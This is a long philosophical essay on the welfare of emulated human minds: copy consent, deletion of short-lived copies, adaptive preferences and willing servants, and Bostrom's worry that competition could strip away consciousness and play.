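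Researchers could also compare copies from the same line in different jobs. If one copy in a thousand chose to end in one job and one in twenty did in another, the jobs would probably be responsible for the difference, because the copies began with the same temperament and the same fear of death. Nobody can run such a closely controlled comparison on humans. The comparison would show which job was worse, but not whether life in either was worth living.

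### Agreeing on a copy's behalf

When the lawyer agrees to be copied, the copy does not yet exist, so it cannot consent. That alone can't make the copying wrong, since nobody consents to being born. But an em's copy is in a stranger position than a child, because it remembers agreeing to be copied.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* describes the reverse case. Shriya dies and is replaced by a copy restored from a five-month-old backup. The original Shriya had promised to give lectures after that backup was made, so her replacement doesn't remember promising. A copy seems more bound by an agreement it remembers making than Shriya's replacement is by a promise she doesn't remember. But people who volunteer for a medical trial may still withdraw partway through. Likewise, if a copy agrees in the morning to be deleted at five, but at five it wants to go on,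 remembering the agreement doesn't make it willing.

How much the original's agreement shows depends on who she expects to be afterwards. If she makes 999 copies to work while she goes on holiday, and thinks she is equally likely to wake up as any of the thousand, she should expect to wake up as one of the workers, so she has good reason to ask what the work is like. If she is certain she will be the one on holiday, her agreement is no evidence of whether the copies' lives are good.

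A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* thinks it would be easy to find people who cared only about the beach. Egoists who don't identify with their copies would agree to be copied with hardly any assurances about what happened next. But a copy of an egoist is also an egoist, so it would wake up at a desk with no concern for the person on the beach and no reason to work hard for her benefit. Employers who relied on willing effort would do better with lines of copies who care about each other, and the consent of such lines means more.

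If employers relied on threats, as Caplan expects, they could use the egoists too. An em that signs a contract under threat shows only that it expects signing to be less bad than refusing.

*For The People Who Are Still Alive*, another LessWrong essay, describes a very different preference. Its narrator does not want more future selves, but wants as large a proportion of them as possible to be happy, and would refuse to authorise 999 dull lives for the sake of one pleasant one. If this person agreed to be copied, that would be good evidence that the copy's life was good, but people who refuse such offers would make up a small share of ems.

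The narrator would refuse to authorise 999 dull lives to pay for one pleasant one. If the narrator did agree to be copied, that would be good evidence about the copy's life, but people who refuse such offers would make up a small share of ems.

Poverty weakens consent even when the original cares about her copies. Suppose her lease is ending and she can renew it for a year only by authorising ten copies. The year is worth +5 to her, and each copy's life is slightly bad, at −1. If she counts each copy's welfare equally with her own, the bargain totals −5 and she refuses. If she gives each copy less than half the weight she gives herself, she signs. Her signing shows that the bargain is better for her than losing the lease, but each copy's life is still not worth living.

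The same commenter expects people facing starvation to accept extensive changes to their minds if someone merely promises not to leave them in terrible pain. Hanson replied that a low wage is nothing like slavery. When another reader asked what the difference was, Hanson said most poor people in history were not employees. Unlike peasants with some land, though, an em that rents its own brain would be an employee.

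Consent would be more informative if an em could refuse every job and still keep running. Another participant proposes treating each line of copies as a single citizen with one vote and a basic income, free to arrange its own affairs. This protects the line but not necessarily its members. A critic imagines someone who arranges, before copying herself, for one copy to suffer and the other to benefit. The arrangement can hold only if the suffering copy can't appeal to the law, and in that case a decision made before it existed binds it completely.

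In one respect, ems could give better consent than humans can. Hanson points out that they can watch older copies of themselves in the same jobs. A line could also run one copy for a day and ask it whether the day was worth living before authorising a thousand more. This could be done even if the work is secret. Hanson describes a "safe" in which copies can examine confidential matters and send out a single yes or no, which is enough to answer that question.

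### Copies that last an hour

Hanson expects many tasks done by short-lived copies to take about an hour, partly because of fatigue. According to his figures, quoted in Scott Alexander's *Book review*, mental performance falls by about 0.1% a minute during work and recovers by about 1% a minute during rest. After an hour, a worker performs about 6% worse and needs six minutes to recover. Starting a fresh copy avoids the break.

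Alexander describes a surgeon who sleeps well for one night. The hospital can keep starting copies of her as she was the next morning. Each copy operates until it gets tired, so no surgeon ever needs a second night's sleep.

In some jobs, a copy's ending is part of the service, because a copy that lived on might reveal private information. Hanson suggests that a police copy could search private records, report only crimes and then end, erasing everything else it had learned. Counsellors and auditors could offer the same guarantee of privacy.

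The alternative to deletion is retirement at a very slow speed. Running at a thousandth of human speed costs about $1 a year, but a copy that earns $1,100 a year makes only about 12 cents in an hour. An hour of work would therefore pay for less than seven weeks of retirement, which the copy would experience as about an hour.

### Forgetting an evening or losing a future

Hanson expects ems to regard a short-lived copy that ends as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember. In his blog post "Is Forgotten Party Death?", he compares this to a party that a guest won't remember the next day. Few people would think that the guest dies when he falls asleep. The copy's line is in a similar position, since it continues without any memory of what the copy did.

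Parfit discussed a very similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He had taken sleeping pills that left him awake for a while but erased his memory of the last half hour before he fell asleep. During that half hour he could remember his past, but nobody would later remember what he was thinking. He argued that someone who is about to die, and whose replica will live on, is in much the same position, and should regard this as about as good as ordinary survival. The replica would have nearly all the psychological connections that he thought matter in survival.

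The comparison leaves out that deletion prevents a life the copy could have had, as well as erasing its memories. If the line had kept the copy, there would have been two people, each with a separate life ahead. The party guest loses only an evening's memories, since there would have been one person in the morning even if he had kept them.

Exolymph (2016) objects to Hanson's early remark that soldiers with recent backups needn't fear death. The post says that such a soldier's death is still a death, and that returning to an earlier copy is not the same as continuing to live. It treats this as obvious, and many people would agree, but Parfit meant his argument to challenge that intuition.

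Someone who shares the intuition may have to apply it more widely. In the discussion of *your transhuman copy is of questionable value to your meat*, a reader wonders whether moving a mind from one medium to another is always a copy followed by a death. If so, an em dies whenever it changes hardware, and the person whose brain the scanner destroyed died too. People who believe this would seldom volunteer for a scan, so even before competition between lines began, the first ems would come mostly from people who thought a copy was good enough.

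Schwitzgebel's story suggests that death might be a matter of degree. Shriya loses five months out of 35 years, or a little over 1% of her life. If her last backup had been ten years old, she would have lost more than a quarter of her life, and if the backup had dated from when she was five, the result would have been much more like death. By this measure, a copy deleted after an hour loses almost nothing. An em with fifty subjective years behind it has been awake for roughly 290,000 hours, and the line shares all of them except the copy's last hour.

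The measure looks less reassuring when there are many copies. If a line of ems starts a thousand one-day copies every morning, a thousand days of experience are forgotten for each one remembered. Forgetting an evening leaves a small gap in a person's memory, but nearly everything these ems experience would be forgotten. Even someone who thinks each ending has only a 1% chance of being a full death should expect the equivalent of ten deaths a day.

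Alexander describes a retirement scheme that makes the disagreement clear. A thousand copies pool their savings, then one chosen at random survives to retire and the rest disappear. If each has saved $10, their savings would cover ten years of retirement at normal speed for one copy, or less than four days for each of the thousand. If surviving through another copy is as good as surviving oneself, all thousand get a long retirement. Otherwise, 999 people have each given up their last few days for a one-in-a-thousand chance of ten years.

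### Why death is bad

Philosophers also disagree about whether and why death is bad for the person who dies. Epicurus thought it isn't bad, because the dead person no longer exists to suffer. On his view, only the fear of death and the pain of dying can do harm. Thomas Nagel argued that death is bad because it deprives people of good things they would otherwise have had. Others think it is bad because it frustrates people's desires, especially desires about their own future. These accounts give different answers about whether a calm and painless ending harms a copy.

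| Why death is bad | If another copy's survival is as good as one's own | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| It takes away a good future | The copy loses only its recent memories | The copy loses the whole life it could have had |
| It frustrates desires | The copy loses little, since the line can pursue its aims | The loss depends on whether the copy wants to go on |
| Only fear and pain are bad | No loss | No loss |

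In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), Jeff McMahan argues that the loss of a good future matters less to someone who would have only weak psychological connections to the person living it. Death is therefore less bad for a newborn than for an adult. A short-lived copy has an adult's memories and plans, so on this view deletion would be as bad for it as death is for an adult human, unless the survival of its line of copies makes up for the loss.

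Once a copy is running, another good day would be good for it, so ending it takes something from it. This holds even if its line would never have made the copy without planning to end it, though that could be a reason to think that making the copy did it no harm. Similarly, parents who had a child only on condition that its life would end at ten would still be taking something from a healthy ten-year-old.

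Running a copy for another day costs $2.74, and when income is near subsistence, the same money could pay for a different copy's first day. This explains why a line of copies would delete some of its members, but it doesn't show that those copies lose nothing by being deleted.

### Ems that don't mind

Alexander expects the ems that volunteer for deletion to be those that think it isn't death. If he is right, almost all ems might eventually think this. Their agreement would not be evidence that they were right, because the belief would have spread by making copies cheaper, whether or not it was true.

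A reader of Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias thinks no deeper truth could make the belief wrong. On this view, personhood has no essence, so the question is how a future society would think about its copies, or which extension of our present attitudes would fit them best. This might be right about whether two copies count as one person, but it is harder to accept about everything a copy could lose. For example, whether a deleted copy would have enjoyed its next day doesn't depend on what its society thinks about personal identity.

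If only fear and pain make death bad, selecting for calm ems removes the harm. If death is bad because it frustrates desires, selection removes the harm only when copies no longer want to continue. Copies that still want to continue but accept that they can't are still harmed. If death is bad because it takes away a good future, a calm copy loses as much as a frightened one, and selection has mainly made copies less likely to object.

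A simple experiment could help distinguish accepting deletion from being indifferent to it. When a copy finishes its task, someone could offer it another day of running time, without disadvantaging its line or anyone else. If most copies took the offer, deletion would normally deprive them of something they wanted, even if they would have faced it calmly without the offer. If most declined, they might be satisfied with the day they had, or believe that their line would live their future for them.

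Employers would have some reason to prefer copies that declined to keep running, so selection could gradually turn acceptance of deletion into indifference. In humans, a lack of interest in tomorrow can be a symptom of depression or simply how someone feels after a long and satisfying day. To tell which it was for a copy, researchers would need to know how the copy felt while it worked.

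## If a mind is made to be content with hardship, is its life good?

Suppose researchers could find out how an em felt while it worked, and they learned that Ida, an em who checks company accounts, was happy. She works for all sixteen of her waking hours and has never wanted leisure. She doesn't think her life is hard, though most human accountants would.

Some people object to minds like Ida because they think her life is bad for her, and others because they think it was wrong to make her. Either claim could be true without the other, so it helps to consider Ida's own welfare first.

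### Ida's life according to three theories

Hedonism gives the clearest answer. If Ida's work feels like +1 all day, every hour of it adds to the good in her life, regardless of why she enjoys it or who arranged that. Time off would improve her life only if she enjoyed it more than doing the accounts.

A hedonist would still need to know how the whole day feels. If Ida's first ten hours score +2 each and the last six, when she is tired, score −4 each, the day adds up to 20 − 24, or −4. She could sincerely say that she enjoys her work, because she does for most of the day, and still have a life that is slightly bad according to hedonism.

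John Stuart Mill, a hedonist of a kind, thought pleasures of the intellect and imagination were worth more than those of mere sensation. His test was which pleasure people prefer once they have experienced both. Steve Petersen, in *Designing People to Serve* (2011), answers that the result depends on who takes the test. A mind that loves laundry might see a good production of Shakespeare and still prefer laundry, which would make laundry its higher pleasure. Ida could pass Mill's test in the same way.

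The simplest desire theory also implies that Ida's life is good, because she wants to work and she does. She wouldn't need to enjoy it. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some existing AI systems have wellbeing, whether or not they are conscious. If getting what one wants is enough for a good life, Ida's life could go well even if she felt nothing, and many people would take that as a reason to doubt the theory.

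Parfit raised another difficulty with a case in which someone gets you addicted to a drug that is harmless but gives no pleasure. You wake every morning with a strong desire for a dose, and doses are free. If each satisfied desire made your life better, the addiction would benefit you greatly. Parfit suggested counting only desires about how your life goes as a whole. By this standard, it matters whether Ida is glad to be someone who lives for her work, or merely feels an urge each morning to open the next set of accounts.

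Other desire theorists count what a person would want if she fully understood the alternatives. Humans can only guess at this, because nobody can live two lives and compare them, but an em could come closer to knowing. For $83, Ida's line could give a copy of her a month of leisure, then ask the copy what it wants for the Ida who stayed at work. If the copy is bored and asks to return to the accounts, Ida's contentment looks well informed.

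But the month might change the copy's tastes instead of revealing what Ida would have liked all along, just as someone who smoked for a month might want cigarettes afterwards. Appealing to informed desires also corrects only for ignorance, not for a missing capacity. If engineers had removed Ida's ability to enjoy leisure, the copy would come back bored, however much other people enjoy their holidays.

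On an objective list theory, the answer depends mostly on the job. Few lists include leisure for its own sake, because leisure is valuable largely for what people do with it. If Ida's colleagues are her friends, and she learns how companies work and catches frauds that would have ruined people, she has friendship, knowledge and achievement. If she checks the same kind of invoice for decades, she has little besides her enjoyment.

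Even then, Ida's life could be worth living. A missing good makes a life less good than it could be, but it doesn't add anything bad, so a life with no leisure and few friends may be poor and still be better than no life. To conclude that Ida's life is bad, an objective list theorist would need to find something in it that is bad in itself, such as degradation or subjection to someone else's will.

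### Wants that shrink to fit

Many people hesitate to call Ida's life good because they know that people who have little often come to want little. The social theorist Jon Elster discussed this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), which takes its title from the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox is no longer frustrated, so a planner who tried only to satisfy everyone's wants would see no reason to give it any grapes.

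Elster thought such preferences arise without the person noticing, to relieve the tension of wanting what one can't have. He distinguished this from the self-training of a Stoic or a Buddhist, who chooses to want less. He also proposed a partial safeguard. If someone knows she is free to do something or not, then necessity can't be what makes her want to do it. By this reasoning, Ida's love of work would be less suspicious if she knew that she could stop working and keep running.

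The economist Amartya Sen was concerned with people who had been deprived for most of their lives. In 1944, the year after a famine in Bengal, a survey near Calcutta asked widows and widowers about their health. Nearly half of the widowers said it was poor or indifferent, but only about one widow in forty did, though widows were among the most deprived people in the region. Sen concluded that people in desperate situations may learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so a measure of satisfaction can hide how badly off they are.

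In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks on her head at an Indian kiln for decades. Men there could move up to better-paid work but women could not, and Jayamma accepted this as the way things were. Nussbaum also describes malnourished women in a village without reliable clean water, who apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to discuss it. Their later protests suggest that they had reasons to complain all along but had not thought that anything could change.

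Ida accepts hard work, as Jayamma does, but Sen's survey is weaker evidence about her. A doctor could have examined the widows and found their reports wrong. If Ida says she is healthy and enjoys her work, an examination would confirm both statements. Her critics have to say that a mind can be right about how it feels and still be wrong about how well its life is going.

Serene Khader offers a narrower account in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) because she thinks development workers have been too quick to call poor women's preferences adaptive. In her view, a preference is adaptive in the worrying sense only if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing and formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and if the person would probably give it up after reflecting on it and living in better conditions. She also denies that people with such preferences must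 lack autonomy. For example, a woman who eats last may have sound values and be making the best bargain she can.

Khader's last condition has an odd result for ems. If a month of leisure would change Ida's mind, her preference could count as adaptive. If engineers had made her unable to enjoy leisure, her preference wouldn't count, even though they would have changed her more than poverty does. Khader's definition is meant to help development workers decide when to try to change someone's preferences, so this isn't a mistake in her account. But a mind's life can go badly even when its preferences don't meet the definition.

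### Happiness that is informed and autonomous

The philosopher L. W. Sumner tried to take people's judgements of their own lives seriously without accepting all of them. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), he argues that welfare is authentic happiness. A person is happy, in his sense, if she is satisfied with her life, and her happiness is authentic if it is informed and autonomous.

To be informed, Ida needs to know only the facts that would change how she feels about her life. Suppose she believes that her checks protect pensioners, but her employer uses her only to test software. Her present happiness is not fully informed if finding out would crush her, but it is if she would shrug and say that she likes the puzzles.

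Autonomy is harder to judge, because upbringing shapes everyone's tastes. Sumner excludes happiness that comes from indoctrination, brainwashing and similar ways of bypassing a person's judgement. He thinks we should otherwise accept what people say about their own lives unless we have a specific reason to think they are misinformed or manipulated.

Happiness that fails Sumner's test must still count for something. Suppose engineers alter two ems without their consent, making one cheerful and the other wretched. Neither reaction is autonomous, but almost anyone would rather be the cheerful one. Authenticity therefore seems to make happiness more valuable, or reports of it more trustworthy, without being necessary for happiness to have any value.

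### Who should judge?

The main reply to Elster, Sen and Nussbaum is that their views let outsiders override people's judgements of their own lives. Most people adapt their wants in some way. Someone who gives up hope of becoming a concert pianist, and then finds she likes teaching, hasn't deceived herself. An observer who treats contentment as a symptom of hardship could dismiss anything a poor person says in favour of her life, while accepting every complaint.

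*Superintelligence 18* reproduces a passage in which Hanson makes a similar appeal on behalf of ems. He compares people who reject an em future to parents who consider disowning their children, and says such parents should first study how their children live and ask which of their own values are really central. He points out that foragers criticised farmers, and farmers criticised industrial life, each by the standards of their own era. He asks readers to find out what ems enjoy, what they are proud of and what they would criticise about us, but allows that someone who has done this may still reject the ems' way of life.

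This is good advice about disgust, which people often feel at unfamiliar lives. But the foragers may have been right. If farming brought longer hours and worse health, farmers' pride in their work doesn't show that the change was good for them. An em's belief that its life is good is even weaker evidence, because competition may have favoured ems that believe this, much as it may have favoured the wish to live.

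An objective list theorist may think that Ida is missing a great deal and still have no right to take away her accounts. Forced leisure would end her enjoyment and frustrate her strongest desire, and friendship or art might not replace them. Petersen goes further and says that if a mind designed to love laundry ran out of it, we ought to supply some unnecessarily dirty clothes.

### Chosen, altered or raised for work

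The literature on adaptive preferences concerns people who once wanted other things, or could have. Whether Ida is one of them depends on how she came to love her work.

Suppose Ida began as a human accountant, and an employer chose to scan her from among millions of applicants because she already had no interest in holidays. Elster's criticism doesn't seem to apply to her, because it concerns people who stop wanting what they can't have, like a fox that loses interest in grapes it can't reach. Ida's wants didn't have to change. She also passes Sumner's test fairly easily, since she formed her tastes over an ordinary human life.

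Employers could be wrong about Ida. A person who seems never to have wanted leisure may have given it up at the age of twelve to support her family and forgotten what it was like. Employers would have little reason to find out, since she would work just as hard either way. People who wanted weekends when they were scanned might also stop wanting them after a few years as ems, as Elster described. Offering everyone paid leisure could help distinguish these cases, because people who had only resigned themselves to working might take it, while those who had never wanted leisure wouldn't.

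The human Ida loved her work when she could change jobs or retire at sixty-five. She might not love the same work after two hundred subjective years.

Suppose instead that Ida wanted her evenings free until engineers altered her. *Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024) uses a case by the philosopher Alfred Mele to explain what seems wrong with this. Ann is a hard-working graduate student. Beth is less diligent but is thriving in her own way, until the dean has her hypnotised into being psychologically like Ann. Beth now wants the same things as Ann, but her wants came from the dean rather than developing through her own life, as Ann's did. Sumner would have a specific reason to doubt both Beth's happiness and the altered Ida's.

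The alteration is easier to defend if Ida asked for it. People take medicine to stop craving cigarettes, and a depressed person who starts to enjoy work after treatment really does enjoy it. Much depends on whether she had a real alternative and whether the change was for her benefit. An em that accepts an alteration because it would otherwise lose its hardware is more like Beth than like the patient.

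It is harder to imagine an Ida who never knew anything but hardship. Even the millionth copy of a human accountant would remember school holidays. A mind without such memories would have to grow up among ems, perhaps starting from the scan of a small child, or engineers would have to erase its past. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) raises a similar difficulty about Emma, an imaginary mind whose makers would like her to embrace her mission. They can't create her from nothing with wholehearted enthusiasm for it, as the makers of made-to-order servants can in other thought experiments.

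If Ida did grow up among ems, she may never have lost a desire because of poverty. But if Hanson is right that engineers could not remove any large human capacity, she can probably enjoy music, idleness and long conversations, and might have come to want them if she had been raised differently. The criticism then applies to her much as it does to Jayamma. It loses its force only if her mind has changed so much that she would get nothing from these things.

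An objective list theorist might reply that Ida is still close enough to a human to be missing human goods. This could be true of the first ems, because their brains would be nearly unaltered human ones. The reply is less convincing for minds that have changed a great deal, and no theory gives an exact point at which a mind has changed too much for it to hold.

### Willing servants

Philosophers have debated similar cases involving robots. In 2006, Mark Walker imagined a robot nanny called the Mary Poppins 3000, built with the single goal of looking after your children. When it leaves the factory, it hurries to your house and begs for the job. Walker called it a happy slave because its makers had denied it the ability to choose its own plan of life.

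Petersen took the opposite view in *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007). In 2011 he developed it with the Person-o-Matic, an imaginary machine that makes people to order, from flesh or metal. Using it to make an ordinary baby seems no worse than fertility treatment. Making someone who loves mathematics also seems acceptable, since parents work hard to give their children such tastes. Petersen then considers a person who loves helping others, and finally one who loves folding laundry. Evolution could in principle have produced an exact duplicate of the mathematician or the helper, and nobody would call that duplicate unfree. He argues that if a strong innate desire to do mathematics is compatible with freedom, an equally strong desire to do laundry should be too.

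Petersen's launderers can reflect on their desires, as people can, and he thinks it would be wrong to make one keep doing laundry if it lost interest. He denies that we would be using them merely as a means, because they pursue their own aims while serving us. He is not certain of any of this, and admits that he sometimes can't shake the feeling that something is wrong.

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, think we are right to feel uneasy about minds made to be content with hardship. They discuss a talking cow from one of Douglas Adams's novels whose greatest wish is for diners to eat it. Its mind is as good as theirs, yet it thinks its life matters less than their dinner. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that minds like ours should have enough self-respect to recognise their own worth.

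Self-respect doesn't settle every case, so Schwitzgebel and Garza also compare two conscious spacecraft. Sun Probe wakes up eager to dive into the Sun for science, and does so three days later, in ecstasy. Second Probe grows up with robot parents, goes to school, considers other ways to live, and chooses the same mission. Schwitzgebel and Garza judge that Second Probe's choice is more fully its own, and propose that makers give such minds time to explore other values and perhaps adopt them.

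The scanned Ida had this time as a human, so she resembles Second Probe. The altered Ida is like a probe that had other plans until someone reprogrammed it. The answer for an Ida who grew up among ems depends on whether anyone showed her another way to live.

Copying would make this kind of exploration very cheap. If Ida took a year off at a cost of $1,000 and was then copied a million times, every copy would remember the year, at a cost of a tenth of a cent each. The greater risk to her line is that she might change her mind. If she came back wanting free evenings, she would soon lose her work to a line that had never taken a year off.

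Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, uses a real person, Cam, to show that humble work is compatible with self-respect. Cam is sixty and has cleaned up in a university cafeteria since he graduated there in the 1980s. He likes the job, stops professors to talk about ideas, reads in the evenings and rides his motorcycle through the desert. A worker like Cam would leave if conditions became bad enough. Schwitzgebel contrasts him with Klara, the devoted robot in a Kazuo Ishiguro novel, who can't want anything that conflicts with the needs of the girl she serves.

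Ida could be like Klara or like Cam, and we couldn't tell which from her sixteen hours of cheerful work a day. We would learn more from how she responded if her employer started to cheat her. If employers own ems and select them for obedience, Ida will probably be more like Klara, whereas ems that own themselves would have more use for some of Cam's stubbornness.

Bales objects to creating willing servants because he thinks it impairs their autonomy. He considers the most favourable case, in which the servants are happy, free to leave and never asked to do anything wrong, but want only to serve. He compares them to a wife, described in an essay by Thomas Hill, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he likes. A person whose every desire depends on what somebody else wants hardly governs herself. Bales also thinks we disrespect a mind's agency when we shape its desires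 to make it our tool.

Bales's argument depends on assumptions he calls controversial, including that a person's autonomy depends on her history and her relations to others. Even if they are true, the argument applies only partly to Ida, because she wants the accounts to be right whether or not this pleases anyone. Bales thinks much of what he says also covers machines that simply love housework, but he has in mind machines with no desires outside their service. An em that keeps most of a human mind would have such desires. He makes a similar point about labradors, which people bred to enjoy fetching. They have many desires unrelated to us, and often want to fetch more than we want them to.

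How Ida came to exist may also matter. An employer who alters her to love work shapes her desires for the employer's own benefit, which Bales condemns. If the employer instead copies someone with a lifelong love of accounts, it uses her desires but didn't create them. If contented lines outgrew the others, perhaps no one designed their contentment. Bales says that only an agent can show disrespect, so this part of his argument would apply much less in that case.

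### A bad life and a wrongful creation

A maker can do wrong by creating someone whose life is good. Bales discusses a case by the philosopher Gregory Kavka in which a couple have a child solely to sell it into slavery. Bales and Kavka think the couple act wrongly, even if the child is better off existing as a slave than not existing. A life can also be bad even though nobody did wrong in creating it.

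| | The maker does nothing wrong | The maker does wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The life is worth living** | Parents have a child who grows up healthy | Kavka's couple sell their child, who is still glad to exist |
| **The life is not worth living** | A child suffers from a terrible disease that nobody could have foreseen | An employer knowingly copies an em that feels nothing better than neutral |

Petersen asks who could be the victim if a maker creates a contented launderer. The launderer didn't exist before its desires did. If the maker had created a sculptor instead, the launderer would have gained nothing, because the sculptor would have been somebody else. Philosophers call this the nonidentity problem. Petersen is willing to say that making the sculptor would be better if a maker could make only one. But a maker could make both, and Petersen doesn't think it is wrong to add a worthwhile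 life to the world just because a better one is possible.

Bales replies that an act can be wrong even if it leaves nobody worse off. His example is a husband who changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier while she is out of the room. She may be no worse off, but he has made a choice that was hers to make. Bales also adopts Doran Smolkin's suggestion that we wrong people by creating them without some of the central goods that a flourishing life requires. Both count autonomy among these goods.

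If autonomy is a central good, Ida's life is poorer without it, in addition to her maker having done wrong. This brings Bales's complaint about makers closer to a claim about welfare. A hedonist could agree that the maker did wrong but would deny that Ida's life was worse, as long as she felt just as happy. Schwitzgebel concedes that classical utilitarians, who judge acts by the pleasure and suffering they produce, would probably approve of a world full of delighted servants, but he thinks this counts against their theory.

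The nonidentity problem is a stronger defense for some makers of emulated minds than for others. If an employer scans someone who loves accounting instead of someone who loves holidays, a different person comes to exist, as Petersen says. But suppose the employer takes a saved copy of Ida that wants free evenings and removes that wish before restarting it. Petersen notes that we can't harm a robot body by programming it one way instead of another, because no person exists before the programming. But Ida's file already contains a person's memories and plans. If she survives the change, she can compare her life with the one she would have had without it.

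Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, also argue that makers probably have additional obligations to the minds they create, as parents do to their children. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* points out that even a company that pays its creation fairly can't guarantee that later owners will. A developer that sold copies of Ida might therefore be unable to ensure that they had good lives, even if it intended them to.

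Ida's maker may also have wronged other ems, even if Ida's own life is excellent. Her contented copies compete for work with ems who want an evening with their friends.

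## What could competition remove that makes a life good?

So far, Ida has competed only with recognisably human minds. Later she might face minds that engineers had rebuilt part by part. Hanson's forecast mostly stops before then, because he thinks engineers in the em era could make only small changes. But some people who could accept the first ems worry that a redesigned mind might lose friendship, curiosity or the ability to feel anything, and compete better without them.

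### Does evolution tend towards the good?

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) gives two reasons to doubt what he calls the Panglossian view. On this view, life on Earth began without minds and went on to produce animals that feel and people who reason, so whatever comes next will be better still. The name comes from Pangloss, the philosopher in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that everything is for the best.

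Our past may have been lucky. Suppose life died out on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, before any observers evolved. Observers on the remaining planets would look back on a long record of success, as we do. So we can't tell from our own record whether such success is likely.

The other reason is that even a reliable trend can end. Feelings and play may have helped animals to survive, but software runs under different conditions. Bostrom imagines a future in which organisation and intelligence keep increasing while everything we value disappears. He claims only that we have no good reason to be confident this won't happen.

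### Minds that rent their abilities

In Bostrom's first scenario, engineers learn to separate the abilities of an emulated mind into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. A mind that seldom does arithmetic can then hire an arithmetic module when it needs one. Modules that follow a common standard work with more customers, so competition pushes minds towards the standard.

Suppose a fifth of Ida's hardware runs the parts of her brain that handle conversation. That hardware costs $200 of the $1,000 she pays each year, but she needs it for only one of her sixteen waking hours. If she gives up those parts and hires a language module for that hour, at twice the hourly cost of her own hardware, she pays $25 a year for it and her total yearly cost falls to $825. Once enough accountants do this, the wage falls to about $825 too, and those who kept those parts of their brains can no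 longer pay for their hardware. Bostrom compares minds that keep such abilities to people who knit their own cardigans, which they can do as a hobby but not for a living.

Next, Ida might rent her memory for faces, then her judgement about which jobs to take. No single step looks like a death, but after enough of them there may be nobody left who is Ida, or nobody at all. Bostrom points out that we don't usually think a company has feelings beyond those of its people, or that removing a small piece of brain to treat epilepsy harms someone who lived in that piece. A society made up of modules and vast networks of modules could be rich and clever and still have no inhabitants whose welfare matters. His objection is that none of the machines would be conscious, not that they are made of silicon.

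Whether this happens depends on how well parts of different minds can work together. Bostrom allows that a mathematical module might have to be fitted to a particular language module, and both to whatever makes the decisions. He cites the economist Ronald Coase, who explained that firms employ people instead of hiring a contractor for every task because finding, instructing and checking contractors has costs. Minds might stay whole for the same reason. This would protect the first ems, since the abilities in a human brain are hard to separate. But human-sized minds may be most efficient only when they are made of neurons, which nobody can copy or connect to another brain at high speed.

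### All work and no fun

In Bostrom's second scenario, minds are still conscious but no longer do most of the things people enjoy. He lists humour, love, games, art, sex, dancing, conversation, philosophy, parenting and sport, among other things, and argues that much of the meaning of human life depends on enjoying them for their own sake. He suggests that the fittest minds of the future may do nothing but repetitive work "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

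This could be bad even if the work didn't hurt. A hedonist values everything on Bostrom's list only for the pleasure it gives, so a mind that enjoyed working on the eighth decimal just as much would have lost nothing. According to an objective list theory, it would have lost nearly everything except pleasure. The two theories also disagree about Ida, but she still has the capacity for friendship and might use it at work, whereas competition in Bostrom's scenario removes both the capacity and the opportunity.

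### Why play and art might stop paying

Foragers sang, danced and told jokes although they were poor, so these activities can't just be luxuries of a rich age. Bostrom considers the theory that they signal a person's qualities. A peacock's tail is good evidence of health because only a healthy bird can carry such a burden. Similarly, a quick joke is hard for a slow mind to fake, and a lavish feast shows that the host has food to spare. If future minds also need to show their qualities, perhaps they will keep art and play for that purpose.

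Bostrom doubts that such displays would last among ems. Many displays in nature exist to attract mates, which ems don't need because they can reproduce by copying. Ems could also prove their abilities more cheaply. Lenders already check bank statements instead of looking for expensive watches, and an auditor might inspect a mind directly. If Ida spent a month on a poem to prove her intelligence, the month would cost $83, while an hour's test of one of her copies would cost 11 cents.

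Even if costly displays continued, they might be worthless in themselves. Bostrom mentions the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people of the American Northwest, in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed large amounts of wealth. He says future signals might be like a nightingale's song, or more like a toad's croak.

Some pleasures, such as a joke between colleagues that takes a few seconds, are cheap enough to survive without any of these uses. Ems could even afford to learn the cello, because one member of a line can practise for 5,000 hours, at a cost of about $570, and pass on the skill to a million copies. Playing it would be the larger expense, since every copy has to pay for its own hours. An em might therefore keep a skill it never had time to use, and competition would threaten long, absorbing pastimes more than brief ones.

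### Changing what competition rewards

Bostrom calls minds that stay conscious and keep interests beyond their own success "eudaemonic agents", from a Greek word for flourishing. Their rivals care only about fitness, or act as if they did. He says the eudaemonic agents could lose either by running out of resources and dying, or by living on safely while everyone else multiplied.

Suppose a million eudaemonic ems own their hardware and never increase in number, while a million rivals double every month. After 20 months there are about a trillion rivals, and the eudaemonic ems are about one in a million, although nobody has taken anything from them. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the rivals have used up space and matter that could have supported better lives. But it's not a disaster for the million, whose lives may be as good as ever if they can keep their property.

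He considers two remedies. The first is to stop the rivals from arising. A computer can check that a copy exactly matches its original, but minds also change as they learn, and new combinations of modules could have unexpected effects. Preventing all such changes might require a static society in which nobody could experiment. Prevention would probably come too late anyway, because some people alive today would happily give up leisure to have more copies, and only a few of them would be needed at the start.

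The second remedy is for governments to change which minds are fittest by taxing outsourcing and subsidising whole minds. With a tax of $200 a year on every mind that rents its abilities, the cheaper Ida would cost $1,025, and the original could compete with her again. Bostrom prefers a tax to a ban because outsourcing is sometimes very valuable. An engineer who saved $500 a year by renting modules would still do it and pay the tax. Bostrom doesn't want to eliminate mindless machines either, since robots that feel nothing could do useful work for beings that do feel.

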